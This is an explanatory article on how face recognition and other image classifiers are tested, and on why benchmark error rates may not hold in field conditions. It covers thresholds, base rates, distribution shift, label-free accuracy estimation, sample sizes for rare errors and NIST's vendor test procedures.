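# Testing AI recognition systems for conditions unlike their benchmark data

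## How recognition systems work and how their errors are counted

Face recognition software judges whether two images show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in a crowd or to identify a face from a security camera. It is one of several kinds of recognition system that sort images into categories. Others include clinical classifiers, which mark scans that a doctor should look at, and weapon detectors, which pick out guns. All of these systems make mistakes, and buyers usually judge how many from tests on good images, then use the system on images that are small, blurred, steeply angled or partly hidden.

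How far a test score applies to images unlike the benchmark data depends on what the testers counted and where in the process the errors arose. Among recognition systems, face recognition has the best documented testing, and its terms for errors are settled.

### From camera to decision

London's Metropolitan Police look for wanted people with cameras on a parked van. In *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*, Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald describe how the cameras cover a "zone of recognition", software compares the faces that pass through it with a watchlist of custody photographs, and an officer with a handheld device receives any alert.

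The software first has to detect a face in the video frame and then align it to a standard position. A face it misses at this stage never enters the search. On a busy street, the software may also skip some faces or frames to keep pace with the crowd, so more faces may be left out of the search.

The next step is feature extraction, in which a neural network turns the aligned face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two images of one person and different for images of two people. Templates have no common format. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 203 algorithms, whose templates ranged from under 100 bytes to over four kilobytes. The vendors kept the templates' contents secret, so outsiders can judge such an algorithm only by its inputs and outputs.

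The software then compares the template from the street (the probe) with those in the gallery, the set of reference images, which here is the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score that is meaningful only for the algorithm that produced it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2025 scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match on its scale, while another company's algorithm from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, which was not a match on its own scale.

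A threshold determines what happens after the system produces a score, and the system's owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy. If no score reaches the threshold, the Metropolitan Police's system deletes the passer-by's data after a few seconds. If one does, an officer looks at the match and decides whether to approach the person.

The human reviewers in that last step make recognition errors too, as NIST notes, and image quality also affects them. They can't rule someone out just because the algorithm gives a low score, since that score may come from two different faces or from a bad image of the same face. NIST's error rates measure the software without the human reviewer.

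### Verification, watchlists and investigations

The simplest use is one-to-one verification, such as a border gate checking a live face against a single passport photograph. Testers state its errors per comparison. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that score below the threshold, and the false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that score at or above it. Grother notes that Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for the face lock on its phones. Such a per-comparison rate does not carry over to a crowd search, which compares every face with a whole gallery of strangers.

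Grother calls one-to-many search with a threshold "lights out" because the system completes most searches without a human. NIST further divides these searches by whether the people being searched are likely to be in the gallery. Nearly everyone at a gym door is in the gallery, so the correct result is usually one name, whereas a watchlist camera should usually return an empty list because almost nobody it captures is on the watchlist.

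Investigators commonly search without a threshold. A detective with a still from a shop camera asks for the best 50 or 200 candidates, ranked by score, and an examiner goes through them. If the right photograph is at rank seven with a low score, the examiner may still find it. But this takes more work, and when the person is not in the gallery, every candidate on the list is the wrong person. Retrospective search, meaning the search of a stored image after the event, can also use a threshold, as the Metropolitan Police's does. A reader who knows only that a search was "retrospective" therefore cannot tell which error rates matter for it.

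### Hits, misses and false alerts

A mated search is a search for someone who is in the gallery, and a non-mated search is a search for someone who is not. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), builds its error rates on that split:

- Hit rate (true positive identification rate, TPIR) = mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches
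- Miss rate (false negative identification rate, FNIR) = 1 − hit rate
- False alert rate (false positive identification rate, FPIR) = non-mated searches that return anyone ÷ all non-mated searches

Each rate applies only to particular settings. The full notation for the hit rate is TPIR(N, R, T), where N is the size of the gallery, R the number of candidates the system may return and T the threshold. The false alert rate depends on N and T. When a system always returns a fixed number of candidates, every non-mated search returns someone, so the false alert rate is 100% however good the algorithm is.

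In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) use a clip of one woman, Marcia, who is in the gallery, to show how NIST counts results. The software loses track of her twice, so it runs three searches. In the first, Mary has the highest score, 3.142, and Marcia is third with 1.626. In the second, Mary scores 2.901 and Marcia 2.798. In the third, Marcia scores 4.498 and nobody else scores above 1.616. With the threshold at 4.0, the system returns Marcia once and no one else. NIST counts this as a hit because one successful search per clip is enough. If the owner lowered the threshold to 2.5, the same searches would return Marcia twice, Mary twice and a third woman, Maria, once. At 5.0, the system would not return Marcia at all.

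Real tests repeat this over thousands of searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 reference images, with these results:

| Threshold | False alert rate | Hit rate |
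|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The trade-off between hits and false alerts changes as the threshold is lowered. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the hit rate by seven percentage points and the false alert rate by fewer than three. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 adds less than one point to the hit rate but thirty to the false alert rate. Small changes in the threshold can matter with other software too. Speakers at a workshop described by Sadek and colleagues discussed a test of the Metropolitan Police's system in which a threshold of 0.6 led to 4 false flags of Black people and a threshold of 0.56 led to 22.

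The trade-off exists because the two sets of scores overlap. Poor images and ageing lower the scores of some pairs showing the same person, while lookalikes and twins raise the scores of some pairs showing different people, so no threshold separates the two sets completely. Because worse images change the scores, a threshold that works well for clear photographs may work poorly for images taken in the street. The National Physical Laboratory therefore warns that users may have to adjust the threshold to the images they search.

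### Why one accuracy figure says little

With no threshold, the Cognitec software put the right reference image first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, so it could be described as "99.9% accurate". With the threshold at 0.90, it missed about 8% of the people it should have found on the same photographs. Both figures are correct, and both come from sharp images with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

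Grother says a face recognition search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the reference photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its defects stay within limits. Even then, he makes exceptions for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of the application.

The mix of people in front of the camera matters as well. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 20 of them on the watchlist, and the system has a 90% hit rate and a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000. Of the 20, 18 set off an alert. Of the other 99,980, about 100 do. Officers receive roughly 118 alerts, and about 85% of them point to the wrong person. In general, if w is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist,

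share of alerts that are correct = (w × TPIR) ÷ (w × TPIR + (1 − w) × FPIR)

A better hit rate hardly helps here. Even if the system caught all 20 wanted people, about 83% of alerts would still be wrong. A false alert rate of 1 in 10,000 would reduce that share to about 36%, as would having ten times as many wanted people in the same crowd with the original software. Two forces with identical systems can therefore report very different shares of wrong alerts if the proportion of wanted people differs between the streets where they use them. The "false alert rate" and the "share of alerts that are false" have different denominators, so readers of a press release that gives one can easily mistake it for the other.

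Overall accuracy, the share of all passers-by the system handles correctly, is even less useful. In the example it is 99.9%, because the system makes only 2 misses and about 100 false alerts. A broken system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.98%.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

ISO/IEC define three types of test for measuring these rates. A technology evaluation runs one or more algorithms offline on a stored collection of images, with no live camera, crowd or officer involved. According to ISO/IEC (2007), it is meant to produce many scores that indicate an algorithm's basic ability to tell people apart. The National Physical Laboratory's test is of this type. Although 401 people from casting agencies and the police cadets posed for the probe images, the searches were run later on the stored files.

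A scenario evaluation measures a whole system in a prototype or simulated application, with a recruited test crew. The experimenters know who each person is and whether that person is in the gallery, so they can count misses as well as false alerts. They can also send the same people through again under different lighting.

An operational evaluation tests a system in its real setting, on the people its owner actually uses it on. The main difficulty is establishing ground truth, meaning who each person actually is. *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2012), a further part of the standard, explains that this knowledge is generally missing in live use. An operator can count how often the system identifies somebody, but needs extra observation or controls to turn that count into error rates. For example, officers at a watchlist camera can check the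 identity of the people they stop, but not of the wanted people who walk past.

One remedy is to send a known test crew through the live system, though an instructed crew will probably get different results from the public. Testers also cannot control the weather, light or people's behaviour, and the condition they want to study may occur too rarely to support a statistical conclusion. But operational tests count failures that the other two types often exclude, such as those that occur when a person ignores the instructions or faces the wrong way. A lower score in live use may therefore reflect this wider count as well as worse performance.

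### How field images differ from portraits

Grother calls the range of image conditions within which an algorithm works the "capture envelope". A passport photograph falls well within it. Images from the field can fall outside it in several ways, often at once.

| Departure from a portrait | How it harms a match |
|---|---|
| Few pixels between the eyes | Fine detail disappears, true pairs score lower, and some pairs of strangers score higher |
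| Motion blur or poor focus | Edges smear and true pairs lose similarity |
| Head turned or tilted | Part of the face drops out of view and the rest changes shape |
| Occlusion by a mask, sunglasses or another person | Fewer features remain to compare |
| Dim, harsh or uneven light | Shadow or overexposure wipes out features |
| Heavy compression | The file loses detail and gains artefacts that are not part of the face |
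| Old reference photograph | The face has changed, so even two sharp images score lower |
| Poor reference photograph | Every search for that person starts from a damaged template |

The same amount of blur lowers the scores of true pairs more when the face is small than when it is large. In the preliminary study *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, Yang (2025) measured synthetic blur as a fraction of the distance between the eyes and found that these scores fell as the fraction rose.

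Most of these defects cause misses, but some can also cause false matches, so a bad image can still harm bystanders. Grother shows that images as small as 32 by 24 pixels can produce a high match score for two different people, and that turning the head sideways can increase both false matches and misses. The evidence is weaker for overexposed images, where NIST describes false matches only as anecdotal.

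Face recognition also now works in a wider range of conditions. In a 2026 demonstration, Grother enrolled a man's 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of him. Photographs in shadow, and even one in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. One man's photographs are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that a turned head does not always prevent a match.

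How much a defect raises the miss rate depends on the threshold. A defect may lower a true match's score below the threshold for an alert, yet the score may still be the highest in the gallery and put the match at the top of an investigator's list. NIST measured this effect for ageing in 2018. Without a threshold, one Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches when the photographs were up to two years apart, and in 1.6% when they were more than 14 years apart. With the threshold set to give one false alert per 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery, the miss rate rose from 2.7% to 25.9% over the same span.

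## Theory: why a benchmark score may not hold elsewhere

A test score is an average over the images and people in the test. It holds for a street or a hospital only if the data there resemble the test data in every way that affects errors. When the data a system processes in use differ from the data used to train or test it, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. In a face search, the images, the mix of people and how often wanted people appear can all change.

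A change in how often targets appear is the easiest to allow for. The hit rate and the false alert rate stay the same, so a tester can use the new proportion of targets to recalculate what share of alerts will be correct.

Predicting the effect of a change in the mix of people requires more information, namely the error rate for each group and the mix at the new site. The overall error rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including one for recognising land use in satellite photographs. In its example, the model is right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. A test with nine American images for every African one would give an accuracy of 53%, while a user with the opposite mix would get 35% from the same software.

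Reweighting the test images does not help when the new images are unlike any in the test. For example, a tester cannot estimate accuracy on blurred portraits by reweighting results from sharp ones.

### Moving scores and a fixed threshold

In an invented example, a recognition system's scores for pairs of images of different people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0. Its scores for pairs of images of the same person follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the owner sets the threshold at 3.72, about 1 in 10,000 different-person pairs will score above it. About 1% of same-person pairs will score below it, because 3.72 is 2.28 standard deviations below 6.

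Now the owner moves the camera to a darker street. Suppose the poor images lower the true pairs' average from 6 to 4. They may also make strangers look slightly more alike, raising the average for pairs of strangers to 0.5.

| Images and threshold | False matches per 10,000 comparisons | True pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test images, threshold 3.72 | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| True pairs' average falls to 4, threshold 3.72 | 1.0 | 39% |
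| Strangers' average also rises to 0.5, threshold 3.72 | 6.4 | 39% |
| Same poor images, threshold raised to 4.22 | 1.0 | 59% |

The setting is still 3.72, but it no longer gives the error rates the owner chose it for. Raising it to 4.22 restores the old false match rate, but the system then misses most of the people it should find.

A system's owner may not notice that its miss rate has risen. With 20 wanted people in a crowd of 100,000, a rise from 1% to 39% means about eight more of them walk past without an alert, and nobody counts these misses. Officers would see extra false alerts, but those occur only if the match scores of people who aren't wanted rise.

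Real scores may not follow a normal curve. The false match rate depends on the far tail of the distribution of strangers' scores, almost four standard deviations from the centre. A tester who fits a curve to typical scores has little evidence about the shape of that tail.

### How much accuracy falls on natural data

Koh and colleagues measured how much models' scores fell when the data changed for ordinary reasons, such as a new hospital or a new camera. A model that looks for tumours in tissue slides was right on 93.2% of slides from the hospitals in its training data, but on only 70.3% of slides from another hospital, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. The score for naming species in photos from camera traps, which photograph wildlife automatically, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 at new locations.

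Part of such a gap may arise because the new data is harder, regardless of the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, which makes individual heads harder for software to pick out. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture that included images from the new regions. It scored 63.3% on those regions, against 49.6% for a model trained without them, so most of the difference came from the unfamiliar data. The tumour figures compare slides from different hospitals without this control, so some of the 23-point drop could reflect harder slides.

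These drops are also larger than a typical user should expect, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell. They left out several real shifts that reduced accuracy only slightly, including one in which software recognised objects in road scenes from new places. A shift is therefore a reason to test again, but knowing that one exists is little help in predicting how much accuracy will fall.

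### Predicting accuracy without labels

Retesting a system requires labelled footage, which for a face search means knowing who each person in it is. Unlabelled footage is much cheaper, and researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from it.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of shift. Even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled images does not determine the accuracy, because the relation between images and correct labels may have changed. Suppose a gym door normally accepts 99% of the faces it sees, but one week accepts only 80%. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a fifth of that week's visitors were strangers, whom the system rightly refused, or a dirty lens made it refuse a fifth of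 the members.

An estimate therefore needs an assumption that rules out some of the possibilities. One such assumption is that the scores form a mixture of normal distributions, with strangers and members appearing as separate humps. Under that assumption, *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) derives error bounds that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled scores. This could help at the gym door, but much less with a watchlist, where 20 wanted people among 100,000 make a hump too small to see.

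A tester can reweight individual labelled test images, rather than groups, by how common each kind of image is in the new data relative to the old. Garg and colleagues state two conditions for this method. Every kind of image in the new data must also occur in the old, and an image of a given kind must be equally likely to carry a given label in both.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the second condition fails. The model used customer records from a music streaming service to predict who would cancel. In one simulation, the customers became less active. In another, a database fault wrongly recorded a random half of them as inactive. The rival method, optimal transport, pairs each new record with an old one and reuses the old record's label, which assumes that only the recording changed. The table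 gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumed but did worse than no correction for the other. The same distinction applies to cameras. Reweighting can adjust a face test for an older crowd, but a dirty lens is a recording fault that changes what a low score means. A new street usually brings both changes, and when both were present, neither method did better than no correction. Leest and colleagues had more success when they identified the fault separately and reproduced it on labelled records, which is similar to degrading labelled photographs in a laboratory.

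Buyers choosing among several products want to know whether the one that does best on the test will also do best in use. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models on old and new data and found that it often would. One comparison used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. All 219 models in that comparison were less accurate on the second set, but when each model's two scores were plotted against each other, the points lay almost exactly on a line (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit).

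The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into the matching point on a normal curve. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for ImageNet-V2. For a model with 80% accuracy on the old test, the transformed value is 0.842. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives 0.487, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 69% on ImageNet-V2. The prediction is precise, but finding the line first required labelling the new photographs.

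The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The new hospital could hardly have used the models' original test scores to choose among them.

Across models, accuracy on old and new data can correlate strongly overall even when the models with better old scores do worse on part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched new data for such subsets. At one camera-trap location, the overall correlation was 0.89, but it was −0.77 on about 1,000 images (16% of the total), which tended to show partly hidden animals or infrared scenes. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the overall correlation was 0.86, but it was −0.60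 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

A search for bad subsets tends to find some, so users can't infer from their size how often to expect trouble. But Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models that weren't used to select them, and found that randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it matters here because hidden faces and infrared cameras are common in surveillance.

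In theory, these reversals can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, such as a background that often appears with an animal in the training photographs. The shortcut raises the model's benchmark score but lowers its score on photographs with different backgrounds. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features of the images, can be enough to make the correlation between the two scores negative. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift exposes shortcuts, and finds that most popular benchmarks do not meet them. The line's good record is therefore partly due to which datasets researchers chose.

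Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and Garg and colleagues use it to estimate accuracy on new images. If a model is right on 90% of the old test images, they find the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, then count how many new images exceed it. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy is 75%. They assume that confidence falls along with accuracy. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method fails when a model is confident in its wrong answers.

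Two classifiers agree when they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy. For the model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the estimate for ImageNet-V2 is 71%, two points above the accuracy measured on labelled photographs. Across the datasets where agreement was linear, the average error was at most two percentage points.

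Before relying on the agreement figures, a user can check whether they form a line. On tissue slides from a new hospital, neither the agreement figures (R² of 0.23) nor the accuracies formed one. The method can mislead when networks make the same mistakes, because agreement stays high even if blur leads every network to the same wrong answer. It also needs several networks, and a police force often has only one vendor's product.

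*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It tested only whether each method ranked the models in the right order, which is easier than estimating each model's accuracy. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means the ranking was unrelated to the correct order, and a negative number means the method tended to rank worse models higher.

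| New data | What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption of small photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | Location of camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| CelebA | Hair colour, tested on blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 |
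| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays, tested on ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Nine of the ten methods passed Yu and colleagues' mark of 0.7 on the artificial corruptions, but none passed it on the camera traps. Earlier papers had mostly used artificial corruptions, which explains their better results. In the hair-colour case, most blond people in the training photographs were women, so the models learned to associate blond hair with women and were confident even when they wrongly classified blond men as not blond.

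*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested 50 models that recognise targets in radar images, and examined whether the share of images classed as similar to a model's training data predicted its accuracy. The correlation was significant on only one of four image sets, where it was weak, at 0.30 to 0.36. An alarm for unfamiliar images can therefore alert an operator to a change without indicating how many errors will follow.

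Newer methods use information beyond the model's own answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, broadly trained model as a reference. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses how often each label appears in the training data, and most of its estimates of a detector's error rate were within 0.1 of the true rate.

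That is useful for noticing that a detector has stopped working, but it is far too coarse for measuring a false alert rate. Under good conditions, Baek and colleagues achieved an error of two percentage points, which is 20 times a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000. Measuring rates that small requires labelled trials.

### How many trials a rare error needs

Suppose a system raises no false alerts in a test. Its true rate may still be above zero, and the number of trials limits how far above. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

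upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean run of 300 passes is thus compatible with a false alert rate of 1%. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 for most live deployments, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Showing that takes about 3,000 non-mated passes with no false alert. A single false alert raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and the tester then needs about 4,700 passes.

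Misses are more common, so they are easier to measure. If the true miss rate is 10%, 400 independent passes give an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

### Repeated walks by one person

Testers rarely recruit 3,000 people. They ask a few hundred volunteers to walk past the camera several times, and those walks are not independent. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist on the first walk will probably still do so on the tenth. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each person makes m walks and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's walks,

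design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective trials = total walks ÷ design effect

If 400 people walk ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 4,000 walks are equivalent to about 727 independent ones. With no false alerts, the upper bound on the false-alert rate is then about 1 in 240, whereas a tester who treated every walk as independent would calculate 1 in 1,300. If ρ were 1, the test would have the equivalent of only 400 independent trials.

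The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software shows how strongly false alerts can cluster in a few people. The test used video of 401 volunteers making 3,988 walks past police cameras. At a threshold of 55, three people set off all seven false alerts. The averages for each group imply that one woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks. At a threshold of 45, 27 people set off 48 false alerts.

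To account for this, the laboratory calculated a rate for each person and based its standard errors on the spread between people. At threshold 55, it reports a false alert rate of 0.17% with a standard error of 0.13%. Treating the walks as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.07%. The ratio of the two standard errors implies a design effect of about 3.8 and a ρ of about 0.3, although three people are weak evidence for either figure.

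When a test produces no errors, its data can't be used to estimate ρ, so a cautious tester uses the number of people as the sample size instead of the number of walks. Results can also cluster by day and place. All five days of filming for the Corsight test were bright and sunny, so more walks on those days would not have shown how the system performs in rain.

### Larger watchlists

A longer watchlist gives more opportunities for a false match. If f is the false match rate for one comparison, N is the number of images on the list, and the comparisons are independent,

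false alert rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f, as long as N × f is small.

The National Physical Laboratory relies on this proportionality between watchlist size and false alerts. It ran the Corsight test against a list of about 180,000 images, far more than police have used in live deployments, because a short list would have produced too few false alerts to count. It then divided the results by ten to get a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 at threshold 55, and by a hundred to get 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

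The rule fails when the false alert rate is no longer small. With f at 1 in 10,000, a list of 1,000 gives a false alert rate of 9.5%, close to the 10% that proportionality predicts, but a list of 10,000 gives 63% instead of the predicted 100%. The rule also fails for software that adjusts its scores to the length of the list, because f then changes with N.

The images on the list may not be independent either. The laboratory's 180,000 photographs show about 116,000 people, some of them several times, and a passer-by who resembles one photograph of a person is likely to resemble the others. Removing duplicates would therefore reduce false alerts by less than the number of images removed would suggest. The laboratory also used equal numbers from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. A real watchlist dominated by one of those groups could produce more false alerts for passers-by in that group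 and fewer for everyone else.

Clustering also changes what a scaled rate means. Suppose a single custody photograph caused all five of that woman's alerts. If a list one tenth as long is drawn at random, there is a nine in ten chance that it omits the photograph and she sets off no alerts. Otherwise, she still sets off an alert on about half of her walks. Her average alert rate over many possible lists falls tenfold, as the formula predicts, but a police force uses only one list, on which her rate is either unchanged or zero.

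An owner who lengthens the list can raise the threshold to hold the false alert rate steady, but this lowers the hit rate. In the Corsight test, the false alert rate halved with about every 3.5-point increase in the threshold, so a list ten times as long needs a threshold about 12 points higher. Raising the threshold from 45 to 57 lowered the hit rate from 94% to about 88%.

Scaling and clustering both affect how to interpret a test with no false alerts. The Corsight test produced none at threshold 63, and the laboratory gives the expected rate for an 18,000-image list as below 1 in 20,000. The 3/n bound does not support a rate that low. It gives about 1 in 13,000 if every walk was independent, 1 in 3,500 with the design effect found at threshold 55, and 1 in 1,300 if the tester counts people instead of walks. All three still meet the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000, for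 a crowd and watchlist like those in the test.

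## NIST vendor tests on still photographs

NIST uses an archive of millions of photographs, mostly mugshots, to test the face recognition software that companies sell to border agencies and police forces. The archive is large enough for NIST to measure how often very rare errors occur, which would not be possible with a few hundred volunteers. NIST called these tests the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023 and now calls them the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which has one part for one-to-one verification and another for one-to-many search.

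### How NIST runs the tests

A developer first compiles its software into a library, a file that other programs can run but that hides the source code. The library must fit NIST's C++ interface, so that NIST can run any company's software with the same commands. Entry is free and open to developers from any country. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) gives results for 127 algorithms and names the developer of each.

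Every library processes the same photographs under the same commands, so a difference between two scores comes from the software. The sealed file also protects trade secrets, but it hides why an algorithm failed on a photograph, which makes it hard to predict which other photographs the algorithm would fail on.

NIST never gives developers the police photographs, so they cannot train on them. NIST does not train the software either, and the software stays the same throughout the test. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), this matches normal use because customers rarely retrain such software on their own images.

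Developers can still adapt to the test indirectly. In 2018 NIST gave them technical feedback between rounds. Testing is now continuous, and a developer may submit a new version every four months under the rules in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). A company that submits many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one fits its product a little to NIST's archive, even though its engineers never see the photographs. When researchers tested ImageNet models on newly collected photographs, the models' scores fell but their ranking barely changed. If face recognition behaves the same way, repeated testing inflates NIST's scores more than it distorts its rankings.

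NIST also limits hardware and running time. By 2019 it had stopped accepting one-to-one algorithms that need a graphics processor (NIST, 2019). In the video evaluation, which uses the same kind of sealed library, Hom and colleagues allow 1.5 seconds on a single processor core to turn a still image into a template, and they reject code that crashes. Such limits stop a developer from winning with software too slow to use. They also mean that a product built for graphics processors, or a smaller version for a phone, may be more or less accurate than the one NIST tested.

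NIST has labels showing which of the people it searches for are in the gallery, so it can count both misses and false alerts. Some of these labels are wrong. If the police recorded one man under two names, a search for him can return his photograph under the other name, which NIST will count as a false alert. Grother lists these errors, along with twins and siblings, as the reasons some supposed strangers in a gallery of 12 million mugshots get very high scores.

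For searches with a threshold, NIST compares algorithms at a fixed false alert rate, such as 1 in 1,000. It finds the threshold that gives each algorithm that rate on NIST's own photographs, then reports how many people the algorithm misses at that threshold. This makes algorithms with different score scales comparable, but the reported miss rate assumes a threshold that already suits the images. A police force without labelled images from its own site can't set its threshold this way, so it has to pick one before it knows what scores the local crowd and camera will produce.

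NIST publishes the results and updates them as new versions arrive, but a buyer may still struggle to find the product on offer. The entries in the 2018 and 2019 reports were prototypes from the developers' research laboratories, which may differ from the products they were selling. The 2019 one-to-one report listed only two algorithms per developer, so an older version that a customer still used could drop out of the current table and appear only in past editions. The version matters because NIST (2020) found that miss rates could differ tenfold between algorithms from the same developer.

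### Photographs that the camera never took

A test on stored images starts after the photograph is taken. Grother, Ngan and Watson of NIST point out in their *NIST Symposium* slides that such a test therefore leaves out the camera's rejections. They compare a camera that accepts every picture with one that first checks for a usable face. The camera that checks will fail to capture some people, but the matching software will make fewer errors on the rest.

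Suppose 1,000 travellers use a border gate and 50 of them look away from the camera. The software fails to match 40 of those 50 and 5 of the other 950. Its miss rate is 4.5% if the camera accepts every picture and 0.5% if the camera rejects the 50 bad ones. Whether rejecting them makes the gate work better depends on whether those travellers then give a usable picture. If all 50 look up and the second picture is good, hardly anyone needs an officer. If they never give a usable picture, 55 people need one, compared with 45 at a gate that accepts every picture.

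Even a correct test on photographs from either camera would not measure how many of the airport's travellers get through. The problem is worse for a watchlist camera, because people in a crowd do not stop for a second picture.

### What the archive contains

The 2018 one-to-many test used four sets of images.

| Images | Number | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Police portraits, fairly well controlled | 26.6 million, of 12.3 million people | Other police portraits |
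| Webcam pictures from detention centres and similar places | 3.2 million | Police portraits |
| Press and amateur photographs ("wild" images) | 2.5 million | Each other |
| Faces cropped from surveillance-style video | 90,000 | Police portraits |

The portraits made up about 82% of the images and the surveillance faces about 0.3%. The surveillance faces still numbered ninety thousand, which is plenty for measuring a miss rate. Their small share becomes a problem when people quote a single figure from the report, because that figure is nearly always for the portraits.

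Later editions moved further from street images. In 2019 NIST tested 200,000 side views and no longer listed the surveillance faces among its image sets. The February 2020 edition also lacked the wild photographs and used only frontal mugshots, side views and webcam pictures. NIST then added searches that compare visa photographs with pictures from border desks and unattended kiosks. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's commentary on the results of March 2023, describes the border-desk photographs as supervised and the kiosk photographs as unsupervised. No officer tells people at a kiosk where to look, so their pictures are probably the closest of these to field conditions, although they still want to be recognised. NIST tests people who are not cooperating mainly in a separate video evaluation.

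The wild photographs came from the internet, so developers might already have trained on them, even if NIST kept its selection secret.

A test can be easy even when its photographs are difficult. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark that academic researchers used for years, consists of unposed pictures, yet Grother and colleagues call it an easy task. An algorithm only has to decide whether two pictures show the same person, and the benchmark tolerates a high rate of false matches. A search among millions of photographs requires a much lower rate.

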